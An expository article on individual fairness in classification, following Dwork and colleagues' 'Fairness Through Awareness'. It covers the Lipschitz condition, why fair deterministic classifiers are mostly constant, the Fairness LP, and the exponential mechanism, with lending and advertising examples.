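# Fairness through awareness and the case for randomised classifiers

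## What does fairness through awareness ask of a classifier?

Fairness through awareness is a mathematical framework for classifying people without discriminating among them unfairly. It applies to any *classifier*, meaning any rule that assigns people to outcomes, such as whether they get a loan or a university place, or which advertisement they see. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) introduced the framework. Its central requirement, now called *individual fairness*, is that people who are similar for the task at hand get similar chances of each outcome. It refers to chances because a classifier in this framework may draw a person's outcome at random.

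### An advertising network and a bank

The framework developed around a real case. In August 2010, Emily Steel and Julia Angwin described a tracking company called x+1 in The Wall Street Journal's *On the Web's Cutting Edge, Anonymity in Name Only*. From a single click, x+1 worked out that one website visitor was a young parent in Colorado Springs who lived on about $50,000 a year, shopped at Wal-Mart and rented children's videos. The company sorted people into 66 groups, including "White Picket Fences", which covered people aged 25 to 44 with children, some college education and a median household income just over $50,000. The bank Capital One used x+1's calculations to decide instantly which credit cards to show first-time visitors to its site.

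The worry is *steering*, the illegal practice of guiding members of minorities towards worse credit offers. According to Fox News' *Online Advertisers Know All but Your Name*, Capital One replied that it did not use the full range of x+1's targeting technology and that visitors could still apply for any card they wanted. That reply answers a charge of refusing people outright, but it does less against steering, which works through what a person sees first.

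Dwork and colleagues divide the work between a *data owner* and a *vendor*. The data owner holds the information about individuals and runs the classifier. The framework assumes that the data owner is trustworthy, which may not hold in the example, where it is the tracking company x+1. The vendor, here Capital One, wants people sorted and need not be trusted. It states how bad each possible assignment would be for it, and the data owner follows those preferences as far as the fairness requirement permits.

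This division of labour is safe because of a property called *post-processing*. Once the data owner has assigned visitors to groups fairly, the bank can use any method, random or not, to turn a group label into a particular card, and the result still meets the fairness requirement, provided the bank works from the label alone. The vendor also benefits, because it can spend what it likes on market research without having to prove to a regulator that its motives are innocent.

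### Why deleting race and sex does not work

Withholding race from a classifier does not stop it from discriminating by race, because other data carry the same information. Dwork and colleagues call this approach "fairness through blindness", and later writers often call it "fairness through unawareness". *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the examples of names on a résumé and browsing histories, both of which can reveal gender. In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Sharma (2026) lists ZIP codes, surnames and occupations as examples from lending, and points out that the length of a person's credit history can stand in for age. Features that reveal little individually may also reveal a good deal together.

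Dwork and colleagues call this *redundant encoding*. Its best-known form is redlining, in which lenders refuse or limit services to whole neighbourhoods because the people who live there are poor or not white. The lender doesn't have to ask about anyone's race. Online, the encoding can be much harder to spot. They argue that deleting the "sex" and "interested in" fields from a Facebook profile would almost surely not hide that a man is gay, and cite an informal study that predicted whether a man was gay from the sexual preferences of his male friends. Such an encoding can do damage even if nobody intends it or knows about it.

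Facebook later provided something close to a real-world test of blindness. Its Lookalike Audiences tool took a list of people from an advertiser and found other users who resembled them. After fair-housing groups sued, Facebook agreed in March 2019 to offer a modified version for housing, credit and job advertisements, called Special Ad Audiences, which ignored age, gender, relationship status, religious views, school, political views, "interested in" and ZIP code. Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues compared the two tools in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (2019). They used public voter records to assemble lists of 10,000 people with a known demographic make-up, fed each list to both tools, and ran the same bland advertisement for Google Search to the resulting audiences. When the list contained only women, the audience that received the advertisement was 96.1% women with the original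 tool and 91.2% women with the modified one. With lists drawn from a single age bracket, the two tools again produced nearly the same skew.

The lists were lopsided on purpose, and Facebook's delivery system adds a tilt of its own: a list that was half men led to an audience of about 70% men. But that tilt affects both tools alike, so it cannot account for how little changed when Facebook took the fields away. Facebook's parent company, Meta, stopped using the tool for housing advertisements under a June 2022 settlement and developed a new system to address disparities in delivery, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*

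Blindness to group membership can also do harm by hiding something the decision-maker needs to know. Dwork and colleagues imagine a minority culture that steers its most talented students into science and engineering and its less talented ones into finance, while the majority does the reverse. An organisation that wants the most talented people but knows only the majority's habits might select for finance. It would then pick the wrong members of the minority because it ignored who belonged to which group. It has to take group membership into account to see that a minority engineering student and a majority finance student are alike in talent.

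The "awareness" in the title addresses both problems. Someone publishes a measure of how different any two people are for the decision in question, so that others can dispute and refine it. Dwork and colleagues imagine a regulator imposing this measure or a civil rights organisation proposing it, though they concede that obtaining a good one is among the hardest parts of their scheme. The measure may draw on protected traits where that makes the comparison more accurate. Dwork said in an interview excerpted by The Living Library that a fair classifier may need information that people would instinctively hide.

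US credit law, by contrast, restricts the use of protected traits. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's April 2026 rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), lets a statistically sound scoring system use age as a variable but no other protected trait. It forbids neutral-looking criteria only where a lender designs or applies them as proxies, intending to favour or disfavour people by protected trait. It also drops the "effects test", under which a neutral practice could count as discriminatory because of its results. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announced that two organisations, including the National Urban League, sued over the rule on 29 October 2026. While the rule stands, a lender that built race into its measure of similarity, even to correct an unfair comparison, would probably be breaking it.

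### The condition itself

Let V be the set of individuals and A the set of possible outcomes. In the simplest case A has two members, 1 for yes and 0 for no. A *deterministic classifier* always gives the same person the same outcome. A *randomised classifier* M gives each person x a probability for every outcome, then draws x's outcome according to those probabilities, which together are written Mx. A deterministic classifier is the special case in which, for each person, one outcome has probability 1.

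The *similarity metric* d measures how different two people x and y are for the task, as a number d(x, y). If d(x, y) is 0, the classifier must treat the two alike. The distance is never negative, it is the same in both directions, and everyone is at distance 0 from themselves. Mathematicians usually also require the triangle inequality (going from x to z by way of y is never shorter than going directly), and Procaccia and de Raaij (2026) include it in their Harvard lecture notes, *Fairness in Machine Learning*. Dwork and colleagues leave it out of the basic definition, though some of their theorems rely on it.

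The odds need a distance of their own. The usual choice is the *total variation distance*, half the summed absolute differences between two probability distributions P and Q:

D_tv(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|, summed over all outcomes a.

Suppose one user sees three advertisements with probabilities 0.10, 0.21 and 0.69, and another sees them with probabilities 0.11, 0.20 and 0.69. The differences are 0.01, 0.01 and 0, so the distance, which is half their sum, is 0.01. With a yes/no outcome, if x's chance of yes is p and y's is q, their chances of no also differ by |p − q|, so the distance is |p − q|.

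Individual fairness then takes the form of a *Lipschitz condition*, the mathematician's name for a limit on how fast a function's output may change as its input changes. For every pair x and y,

D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y).

Two people's chances of an outcome may differ by no more than d(x, y), the measure of how different the two people are. If d(x, y) is 0.1 and x has a 60% chance of a loan, y's chance must lie between 50% and 70%. *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (2026) still uses this as the standard formulation, although several researchers enforce it only between near neighbours because checking every pair in a large population takes a lot of computation.

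Total variation can never exceed 1, which forces a scale on the metric: very dissimilar people should be at a distance close to 1, and similar people close to 0. Dwork and colleagues therefore offer an alternative, the *relative ℓ∞ metric*, which looks at ratios. For each outcome, divide the larger of the two probabilities by the smaller and take the logarithm; the distance is the largest value over all outcomes:

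D_∞(P, Q) = max over a of log( max{ P(a)/Q(a), Q(a)/P(a) } ).

D_∞ has no upper limit, so d can be far below 1 for similar people and far above 1 for dissimilar people. A large d constrains hardly anything. At d = 1, one person's probability of an outcome may be at most e, or about 2.7, times the other's; at d = 3 the factor is about 20. The choice between D_∞ and total variation matters most for rare outcomes. Chances of 1% and 2% are only 0.01 apart in total variation, as are chances of 50% and 51%, but in D_∞ the first pair is about 0.69 apart and the second about 0.02. For the same d, the D_∞ version is stricter, since D_tv never exceeds D_∞. It comes from differential privacy, which is a special case of the fairness condition. If databases take the place of people, and the distance between two databases is a constant times the number of records in which they differ, the fairness condition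 becomes the privacy guarantee.

The condition limits how differently a classifier may treat similar people, but it doesn't require the classifier to treat different people differently. A classifier that gives everybody the same odds therefore always satisfies it, because D(Mx, My) is then 0 for every pair, and d(x, y) is never less than 0. For example, a bank would meet the condition if it picked the card to show each visitor at random, with the same probabilities for everyone, even though it would be making no use of its data.

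The vendor's *loss function* determines which of the fair classifiers is used. L(x, a) is the vendor's loss when person x receives outcome a. The data owner looks for the classifier with the lowest expected loss among those that meet the Lipschitz condition. Vendors with opposite aims can use the same metric. Given a metric for creditworthiness, one advertiser may aim a product at people with poor credit and another at people with good credit. Their classifiers will be very different, but both can be fair.

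Individual fairness compares people, whereas much of discrimination law and policy compares groups. The usual group standard is *statistical parity*, or demographic parity, which requires equal rates of each outcome across groups. A classifier can meet this standard and still treat individuals badly, or treat similar individuals alike without meeting it.

### Eight applicants

In a constructed example, eight people apply to a vendor, four from group S and four from group T. Each has a score between 0 and 1, and the distance between two applicants is the difference between their scores. The vendor wants to accept exactly those with a score of 0.5 or more. Its loss is 1 for each wrong decision and 0 for each right one.

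| Score | Applicants from S | Applicants from T | Vendor's wish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | reject |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 | reject |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | accept |
| 0.75 | 1 | 1 | accept |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | accept |

Without the fairness constraint, the vendor would apply its cut-off, accept half of S and three quarters of T, and have no loss. But the cut-off breaks the Lipschitz condition. An applicant with a score of 0.25 is certain to be rejected and one with 0.5 is certain to be accepted, so their probabilities of acceptance differ by 1 while their scores differ by only 0.25. The rule violates the condition for fourteen of the fifteen pairs with one person on each side of the cut-off. The exception is the pair with scores 0 and 1, whose distance of 1 permits any difference in treatment. Moving the cut-off does not help, because the only deterministic rules that satisfy the condition here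 accept everybody or reject everybody.

Giving everyone the same chance p of acceptance is fair. The vendor then expects 3p wrong acceptances and 5(1 − p) wrong rejections, or 5 − 2p mistakes in all. This total is lowest when p is 1, where the vendor accepts all eight applicants and makes three mistakes. If each applicant's chance of acceptance instead equals their score, any two chances differ by exactly the distance between the two people, so the condition holds for every pair. The two applicants with 0.25 together contribute an expected half a wrong acceptance, the two with 0.5 contribute one wrong rejection, and the two with 0.75 contribute half a wrong rejection. The expected total is two mistakes, one fewer than under the best rule that ignores the scores. The vendor can reduce it further.

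That rule would fail under the ratio measure. The applicant with score 0 has no chance and the next one up has a chance of 0.25, so the ratio of their chances is infinite, which is more than any finite distance allows. Under this measure, if the vendor gave one applicant no chance, it would have to give all eight no chance. Total variation suits the example better because the scores already run from 0 to 1.

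## When does no useful deterministic classifier satisfy it?

For the eight applicants, the only deterministic rules that met the Lipschitz condition were to accept everybody or to reject everybody. The same restriction applies to most populations, and the proof takes only a few lines. Dwork and colleagues omit it, writing only that they will use randomised classifiers "to ensure fairness". The argument appears in teaching material, such as slides for a Duke University course from September 2018, which conclude that deterministic classifiers that are fair in this sense are "useless".

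### The proof

Take a deterministic classifier f, and let f(x) be the outcome that person x is certain to get.

1. Compare two people, x and y. If f(x) and f(y) are the same, their odds are identical and the total variation distance between them is 0. If f(x) and f(y) differ, x has probability 1 of getting f(x) where y has probability 0, and the reverse holds for f(y). Half the summed differences is ½(1 + 1) = 1. The distance is therefore always 0 or 1, with nothing in between.
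2. Fairness requires this distance to be at most d(x, y). If d(x, y) is below 1, the distance cannot be 1, so it must be 0, and x and y get the same outcome.
3. Draw a line between every two people whose distance d is below 1. If a line joins x to z and another joins z to y, then f(x) = f(z) = f(y). This holds even if x and y are themselves at distance 1 or more. Everyone in a connected chain gets the same outcome.

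A cluster is a set of people who are all connected by lines, directly or through others, with no line leading out of the set. A fair deterministic classifier gives everyone in a cluster the same outcome. Any deterministic classifier that does this is fair, because people in different clusters are at distance 1 or more and total variation never exceeds 1. A deterministic classifier can therefore be fair without treating everybody alike exactly when the population splits into at least two clusters. With k clusters and a yes/no outcome, there are 2^k fair deterministic classifiers, two of which are constant.

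The proof does not use the triangle inequality, and it works for any number of outcomes. It applies to a bank choosing among fifty credit cards just as it does to one that only says yes or no, because any two different cards are at total variation distance 1.

The Duke slides state the claim with a blank in it: "Assuming ______, the only fair deterministic classifier is a constant function". The simplest way to fill the blank is to assume that every two people are at a distance below 1, but the proof needs only that a chain of such distances connects everybody. The eight applicants meet only this weaker condition. Those with scores 0 and 1 are at distance exactly 1, but the applicants with 0.25 are less than 1 from both and so connect them. One person anywhere strictly between the two ends would be enough. Sarkar's Edinburgh lecture slides, *Fairness and Machine Learning*, state that "Randomization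 is necessary" and exempt pairs at distance 1. A fair deterministic classifier can treat such a pair differently only if no chain joins the two people.

For the eight applicants, the better constant rule makes three mistakes, the other makes five, and the cut-off at 0.5 makes none. When each wrong decision adds 1 to the loss, the best constant rule makes its mistakes on the smaller group, the people whom the vendor wanted to treat differently from the majority. How much the vendor loses by not randomising therefore depends on how evenly its preferred decisions divide the population. If it wants to accept 95 people out of 100, accepting everyone makes only five mistakes, so "useless" is too strong a word, although the rule still ignores what the data owner knows about each person.

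The argument also applies to the results of a randomised classifier, because once the draw is over, each person's outcome is fixed and the results form a deterministic assignment. If a chain connects all the applicants, then unless all of them are accepted or all are rejected, two people at a distance below 1 get opposite outcomes. Slides for a 2019 University of Waterloo course therefore describe such a classifier as fair only *ex ante*, in the odds people face before the draw, "and this is necessary".

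### The ratio measure leaves no exception

The constraint is stricter under the relative ℓ∞ metric, D_∞. Two different certain outcomes are infinitely far apart, so a deterministic classifier must give x and y the same outcome whenever d(x, y) is finite, however large. It can treat two clusters of people differently only if d puts them infinitely far apart.

For the same reason, a yes/no classifier that distinguishes between people must leave even the strongest applicant some chance of rejection and even the weakest some chance of acceptance. These chances can be tiny. At d = 10, the ratio between two people's chances of the same outcome may reach about 22,000, so one person can have a 99.99% chance of acceptance and another 0.01%.

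Differential privacy needs randomness for the same reason. If a deterministic program gives different answers on two databases, and we change the first database into the second one record at a time, the answer must change at some step. The databases before and after that step differ in a single record, so the distance between them is finite, and the privacy guarantee doesn't allow the program to give different answers on them with certainty.

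### When the population does split

A deterministic classifier can be both fair and useful when the task sorts people into clusters. In the clearest case, a job requires a medical licence and nothing else matters. All licensed applicants are then alike for the task and wholly different from all unlicensed applicants, so every distance is either 0 or 1.

Dwork and colleagues describe a less extreme case, in which something like a credit score separates the population into two groups whose members are very close to one another and very far from the other group. The group with the higher scores gets the better loan advertisement. The data owner can do this without chance if everyone in one group is at a distance of at least 1 from everyone in the other, but not if even one pair is at 0.99. Dwork and colleagues suggest a scale for total variation that puts very dissimilar people at a distance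 "close to one", which is therefore not enough to allow a deterministic rule.

The exception is also fragile because it depends on who is in the population. If only the applicants with scores 0 and 1 had applied, accepting one and rejecting the other would be fair. But if a third person then applied with a score of 0.5, accepting them would violate the condition with respect to the rejected applicant, and rejecting them would violate it with respect to the accepted one. If the first two decisions stand, the vendor could satisfy the condition by giving the third applicant a 50% chance of acceptance.

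There is also a loophole, because any classifier is fair under some metric, as the Duke slides point out. For a deterministic classifier, one such metric puts people with the same outcome at distance 0 and people with different outcomes at distance 1. Anyone who can choose the metric can therefore justify any cut-off, so a gap between clusters supports a cut-off only if there are reasons for the gap other than the decision it permits.

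### Which discreteness matters

The obstacle comes from outcomes that have no halfway point. People differ by degrees, but a yes/no decision has to change all at once somewhere along the way. The fact that a population is finite is a different kind of discreteness, and it helps only when the gaps between people are wide. (Small numbers do cause trouble of their own for rules that demand exactly equal acceptance rates, since nobody can accept half of a group of three.)

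A vendor wants to accept everyone who scores 61 or more on a test marked from 0 to 100. The cut-off is fair only if d(60, 61) is at least 1, so that a single point counts as a maximal difference. If a point counts equally across the scale, any two different scores are at least 1 apart, and the condition forbids only unequal treatment of people with the same score. The vendor could accept only people who scored 37 or 82. If a point counts for more at 60 than elsewhere, the metric already has the cut-off built into it.

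Multiplying every distance by a constant has the same effect. For the eight applicants, a factor of 4 turns the gap of 0.25 into 1, which makes the cut-off at 0.5 fair, along with every other rule that treats equal scores equally. When traits vary continuously, no constant makes a cut-off fair, because there are always people on opposite sides of it who are close enough together to violate the condition. Zuo and Khalili (2026) prove this for fixed thresholds in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, assuming that any difference in people's features changes their score at least proportionately.

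In Zuo and Khalili's setting, applicants can also put effort into raising their scores before the decision, as students do when they take up activities that they expect colleges to reward. The jump remains, but it moves down the scale to the lowest score from which reaching the threshold is still worth the effort. There is also a second jump, in the effort people make. Someone just below that point makes none, while someone just above it makes an effort nearly as great as acceptance is worth to them. Zuo and Khalili show that a random threshold can remove both jumps, as long as the draw does not concentrate too heavily on any narrow range. The difference between two people's chances of acceptance is then the probability that the threshold separates them, which shrinks as their scores get closer.

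Randomising some decisions is not enough, because the chance of acceptance must also change gradually with the score. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023), a paper on reconciling group and individual fairness, examines rules that give everyone between two thresholds the same fixed chance, which still jumps at each threshold. Suppose the vendor rejects the applicant with score 0, tosses a fair coin for those with 0.25 and 0.5, and accepts the rest. The chance of acceptance then rises by 0.5 between scores that are 0.25 apart, twice as much as the condition allows.

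### Outcomes that come in amounts

Unlike a university place, a loan can be a little larger or smaller, but under total variation this does not remove the need for randomisation. If one person is certain to get $100 and another is certain to get $101, their outcome distributions are at distance 1, the same as if the second person were certain to get $100,000. Finer outcomes help only if the distance between distributions reflects how far apart the outcomes are.

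Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020) encountered this problem in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, which studies processes that first select people and then score them, such as hiring a team and later promoting its best member. In one example, Charlie always scores 0.7, while Danielle scores either slightly less or slightly more than 0.7 with equal probability. The total variation distance between their score distributions is 1, although their scores are almost the same. Comparing average scores would fix this case but miss others. A process that always offers a 70% chance of promotion has the same average as one that offers guaranteed promotion 70% of the time and guaranteed refusal 30% of the time, but the people who receive these offers are in very different positions.

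Their solution, the *mass-moving distance*, compares the two distributions by total variation after letting the scores in both shift a little. It is the smallest v for which moving each score by at most v/2 can reduce the total variation to at most v/2. If Danielle's scores are 0.7 − ε and 0.7 + ε, moving both to 0.7 makes the two distributions identical, so the distance is at most 2ε.

If two people are certain to receive the scores s and t, this definition gives a distance of |s − t|, because both scores can move to the midpoint. A deterministic scoring rule is then fair whenever no two people's scores differ by more than the distance between those people. Suppose that the vendor in the constructed example lends each applicant a share of a $10,000 maximum equal to their score. The applicant with 0.25 gets $2,500 and the one with 0.75 gets $7,500. This rule meets the condition without a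 lottery. If the vendor's loss is proportional to the gap between what it lends and what it wanted to lend (nothing or the full amount), the total loss is two full loans, which matches the two expected mistakes when each applicant's chance of acceptance equals their score.

In this sense, giving someone a chance at something indivisible is a way of giving them a fraction of it. When the thing can be divided, as money can, the vendor can hand out the fraction directly. But many important decisions concern things that can't usefully be divided, since nobody can use half a kidney and half a mortgage may not buy a house.

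Giving up total variation also means losing protection against post-processing. Total variation is the largest difference between two people's probabilities of a yes on any yes/no question about their outcomes. If another distance is smaller than total variation for some pair, someone could later use one of these questions to treat them too differently. For example, if two applicants score 0.74 and 0.76, an employer who accepts everyone from 0.75 up will reject the first and accept the second. An outcome-aware distance therefore suits final amounts, such as a bonus or the size of a loan, but is a poor guarantee for a score that somebody else will use to make a yes/no decision.

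### Tolerating some violations

The remaining way out is to relax the condition. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, work with a version that adds a fixed slack β and a multiplier α of at least 1:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ α · d(x, y) + β,

where f(x) is now x's chance of a yes. They consider populations with no gaps, in which any point between two possible people is also a possible person. There, if a single deterministic classifier treats anyone differently, it violates the condition for every β below 1, however large α is. A slack of 1 would permit everything. Even a random choice from a finite stock of deterministic classifiers, at least one of them not constant, cannot bring the slack below one divided by the size of the stock.

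*Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning* (Rothblum and Yona, 2018) also allows a small slack, and it lets a small fraction of pairs violate the condition altogether. It does this so that fairness generalises beyond the training sample, not to make deterministic classifiers acceptable. A classifier that is perfectly fair on the people in a sample may not be fair on the population they came from, but approximate fairness carries over, with slightly looser limits, if the sample is large enough.

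This would not make the cut-off acceptable for the eight applicants, because the cut-off violates the condition for 14 of the 28 pairs. This can work when most people are far from the borderline. Suppose 101 people take the test marked from 0 to 100, one at each score, and the distance between two people is 0.2 for each point between their scores, up to a maximum of 1 at five points. Neighbouring scores are still only 0.2 apart, so a fair deterministic rule must treat everyone the same. The better of the two such rules rejects everyone and makes 40 mistakes. The cut-off at 61 makes none and violates the condition for only 10 of the 5,050 pairs, about 0.2%.

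All ten of those pairs are among the eight people who scored from 57 to 64, who have the most reason to compare themselves with someone on the other side of the cutoff. Rothblum and Yona acknowledge that their guarantee does not protect single individuals or small groups. Using slack instead to cover the pair at 60 and 61 would require a β of 0.8, which would allow two people with the same score to have chances 80 percentage points apart.

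A randomised classifier needs no such allowance here. It can reject everyone at 58 or below, accept everyone at 63 or above, and accept those at 59, 60, 61 and 62 with probabilities of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. No two people's acceptance probabilities then differ by more than the distance between them. Four of the 101 people get a random decision, and the expected number of mistakes is 1.2, compared with 40 for the best fair deterministic rule.

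## How is the best fair randomised classifier computed?

Dwork and colleagues find the best fair classifier by solving a *linear program* they call the Fairness LP. A linear program is a problem of minimising a weighted sum of unknowns, subject to limits on other weighted sums of the same unknowns. Standard software solves linear programs exactly, in time that grows as a fixed power of the program's size.

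### The Fairness LP

The unknowns are the chances themselves. For each person x and outcome a, let Mx(a) be x's chance of getting a. The vendor has already stated its loss L(x, a) for every combination, so the average expected loss is a weighted sum of the unknowns:

minimise (1/|V|) Σ Mx(a) · L(x, a), summed over all people x and outcomes a.

Each person's outcome probabilities must be at least 0 and add up to 1. For every pair of people x and y, the classifier M must also satisfy the Lipschitz condition, D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y), which has to be written in linear form.

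Total variation contains absolute values, which are not linear, but two linear inequalities can replace each one. If x and y receive a "yes" with probabilities p and q, the condition |p − q| ≤ d(x, y) means that p − q ≤ d(x, y) and q − p ≤ d(x, y). With more than two outcomes, the program gets an extra unknown for each pair and outcome, which must be at least as large as the difference between the pair's probabilities of that outcome, taken in either order. For each pair, half the sum of these unknowns may not exceed d(x, y).

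Under the ratio measure D_∞, the condition becomes

Mx(a) ≤ e^d(x,y) · My(a)

for every outcome a, and the same with x and y swapped. The exponential does no harm, because the metric is fixed before the program runs and e^d(x,y) is therefore just a number.

A population of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of constraints grows with the square of the population. A yes/no decision about 10,000 people has 10,000 unknowns and almost 50 million pairs. If the outcomes are the 66 groups that x+1 used, there are 660,000 unknowns, and the ratio measure requires about 6.6 billion inequalities.

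When the metric is the distance between two people's scores on a line, limits on neighbouring scores imply all the others, because the distances between neighbours add up to the distance between any two scores. A thousand distinct scores then need 999 limits instead of 499,500.

### Solving it for the eight applicants

Applicants with the same score are at distance 0 and must get the same chance, which leaves five unknowns. Writing p(s) for the chance of acceptance at score s, the expected number of mistakes is

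p(0) + 2p(0.25) + 2[1 − p(0.5)] + 2[1 − p(0.75)] + [1 − p(1)].

The vendor wants low chances below its cut-off and high ones above it, so the chances should rise with the score as steeply as the condition permits. That leaves only the height of the line to choose. If each applicant's chance equals their score, the vendor expects two mistakes. Raising every chance by t, except for the top applicant, who is already certain of acceptance, adds 3t expected mistakes for the three applicants the vendor wants to reject and removes 4t for the four wanted applicants with scores of 0.5 and 0.75. The total therefore falls until t reaches 0.25, when the applicants with 0.75 also become certain of acceptance. After that, only two wanted applicants still gain, against three unwanted ones, so the total rises again.

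| Score | Applicants | Chance of acceptance | Expected mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The vendor's randomised classifier makes 1.75 mistakes on average, compared with 3 for the best deterministic rule that meets the fairness condition. It decides three of the eight applications without a random draw.

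To prove that no fair rule does better, take one applicant the vendor wants to reject and one it wants to accept, at distance d from each other. If their chances are p and q, the expected mistakes on the two of them are p + (1 − q), or 1 − (q − p). Fairness keeps q − p at or below d, so this pair costs at least 1 − d, whatever the rule. Then match up the applicants:

- Each of the two applicants with 0.25 goes with one of the two with 0.5. The distance is 0.25, so each pair costs at least 0.75, and together they cost at least 1.5.
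- The applicant with 0 goes with one of those with 0.75. This pair costs at least 0.25.
- The other applicant with 0.75 and the one with 1 cost at least 0.

The sum is 1.75, and only the rule in the table attains it. To reach this bound, a rule must accept everyone with 0.75 or more with certainty and give the applicant with 0 a chance of exactly 0.25. The chances for applicants in between must then lie on the steepest permitted line connecting those two points.

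The argument works by adding up constraints of the program to get a lower limit on the loss. Linear programming duality guarantees that such a proof exists for every linear program that has an optimum. A vendor or regulator who doubts the data owner's solution can therefore ask for the proof and check it by addition, without solving the program.

The condition restricts the gaps between people's chances but not their level, so an applicant's chance can depend on who else applies. If two more people with a score of 0.25 joined, the vendor would lose more by setting chances above scores, and the best rule would go back to making each person's chance equal to their score. Applicants with a score of 0.5 would then drop from a 75% chance to 50%.

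The program also does not limit how many people are accepted, and here it accepts 5.75 on average. According to *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026), the same shape, a straight line cut off at 0 and 1, is optimal under individual fairness when the number of places is fixed.

Under the ratio measure, D_∞, randomisation barely reduces the vendor's expected mistakes on the eight applicants. With the same distances, the best chances of acceptance are about 0.44, 0.56, 0.66, 0.73 and 0.79 from the lowest score to the highest, and the vendor expects 2.98 mistakes, compared with 3 if it accepts everybody. Even the applicants with the lowest and highest scores are only at distance 1, so one's chance of rejection can be at most e times the other's. Distances that suit total variation are much too small for D_∞.

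### The same program in privacy research

Dwork and colleagues extend the parallel with differential privacy from the fairness condition to the loss. The outcomes become answers to a question about a database, the analyst who asks it takes the vendor's role, and the loss is the distance between the true answer and the one the analyst gets. The Fairness LP then computes the most accurate private way to answer the question.

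Under D_∞, seeing only the outcome can change an observer's odds that it came from x rather than y by a factor of at most e^d(x,y). The same inequality means privacy when x and y are databases and similar treatment when they are loan applicants.

*Metric differential privacy* is closer still, because it replaces the count of differing records with an arbitrary distance. For example, a phone might report a randomly shifted location, so that the closer two places are, the harder they are to tell apart. Finding the best shifts is the same problem as the Fairness LP, and this field has better records of how large a program people can solve. In *PAnDA*, Liu and Qiu (2025) found that most earlier work handled at most 100 possible locations, and the best about 1,000. Since every location is also a possible report, 1,000 locations mean a million unknowns and up to a billion constraints.

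Their own method reached 5,000 by solving the program only for a small set of anchor locations. Its loss was about 1.36 times the optimum on average, and its guarantee can fail with a small probability. *DISTA-LP* (2026), which spreads the computation over several machines, likewise describes off-the-shelf solvers as impractical at scale. A yes/no decision has only two outcomes instead of thousands, so a data owner could handle more people than this with the same solvers. But an advertising network with millions of visitors still could not list every pair of them.

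### The exponential mechanism

For large populations, Dwork and colleagues borrow a shortcut from privacy research, the *exponential mechanism*, which Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar introduced in 2007. It needs no optimisation. In this setting the outcome for x is another member of the population, y, who acts as x's stand-in, and x then gets whatever y would have got. The mechanism picks y with probability

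E_x(y) = e^−d(x,y) / Z_x, where Z_x = Σ e^−d(x,z), summed over all people z.

The normalising constant Z_x makes the probabilities add up to 1. The most likely stand-in for x is x itself, and the probability falls quickly with distance from x. Because of the post-processing property, the vendor may then apply any rule to the stand-in, including a sharp cut-off.

Lemma 5.1 of *Fairness Through Awareness* states that this mechanism satisfies the Lipschitz condition for D_∞. As printed, the lemma is wrong by a factor of up to two. The ratio between x's and y's chances of getting stand-in z is

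E_x(z) / E_y(z) = e^(d(y,z) − d(x,z)) · Z_y / Z_x.

By the triangle inequality, the first factor is at most e^d(x,y). Z_y can also exceed Z_x by a factor of up to e^d(x,y), because each term in Z_y can be that much larger than the matching term in Z_x. The product is at most e^2d(x,y), so the guarantee is 2d instead of d.

Three people at positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line give a counterexample to the lemma. The person at 0 is their own stand-in with probability 0.665, and the person at 1 has the person at 0 as a stand-in with probability 0.212. The logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities is 1.14, which exceeds the distance between the two people, 1. If a hundred identical people stand at position 2 instead of one, the logarithm rises to 1.94, close to the worst case.

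Halving the exponent, which makes the probabilities proportional to e^(−d(x,y)/2), restores the guarantee because each of the two factors is then at most e^(d(x,y)/2). *Not All Attributes are Created Equal* (2018) proves this version for a general metric. The halving is standard in privacy research, but Rao, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Generating Differentially Private Networks with a Modified Erdős-Rényi Model* that it is unnecessary if the normalising constant is the same for every input, since the second factor is then 1. The constant is the same for the networks they study, but it generally varies in a population of people, where someone in the middle of the population has a larger constant than someone at its edge.

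### How much the shortcut loses

If the loss is the distance between a person and their stand-in, the expected loss depends on how crowded the person's surroundings are, because distant stand-ins are each unlikely but there may be a great many of them. Dwork and colleagues measure this crowding by the *doubling dimension*. If a ball is the set of all people within a given distance of someone, the doubling dimension is the smallest k such that 2^k balls of radius R/2 can cover any ball of radius R. On a line, two half-length intervals cover an interval, so the dimension is 1. In the plane, it takes seven discs of half the radius to cover a disc, so the dimension is a little under 3.

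The paper's Theorem 5.2 shows that the average loss stays below a constant, however many people there are, if the population has bounded doubling dimension and nobody has a neighbour closer than some fixed distance. The number of people within distance r grows roughly as a power of r, but the chance of picking any one of them falls exponentially with distance, so distant people add little to the average loss. The theorem still holds when the exponent is halved, as in the corrected formula, but the constant is larger. For people spaced one unit apart on a long line, the average distance to the stand-in is 0.85 with the printed formula and 1.92 with the corrected one, whether the line holds a thousand people or a million.

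The constant grows at least exponentially with the dimension. Some growth is unavoidable, because Theorem 5.3 shows that for every k of at least 2 there are populations of dimension proportional to k in which every mechanism that satisfies the D_∞ condition has an average loss at least proportional to k.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a very large number of people are placed at random on a high-dimensional sphere, and some fair mechanism has an average loss below k/100. Around a typical person x there are 4^k others, all within distance k of x and more than k/2 from one another. At least a tenth of them get a stand-in close to themselves with probability at least ½. Since x is within distance k of each of these people, the Lipschitz condition gives x a probability of at least ½e^−k of getting a stand-in close to that person. The regions around these people do not overlap, so the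 probabilities add up to at least (4/e)^k/20. For k of 8 or more this sum is greater than 1, which is impossible.

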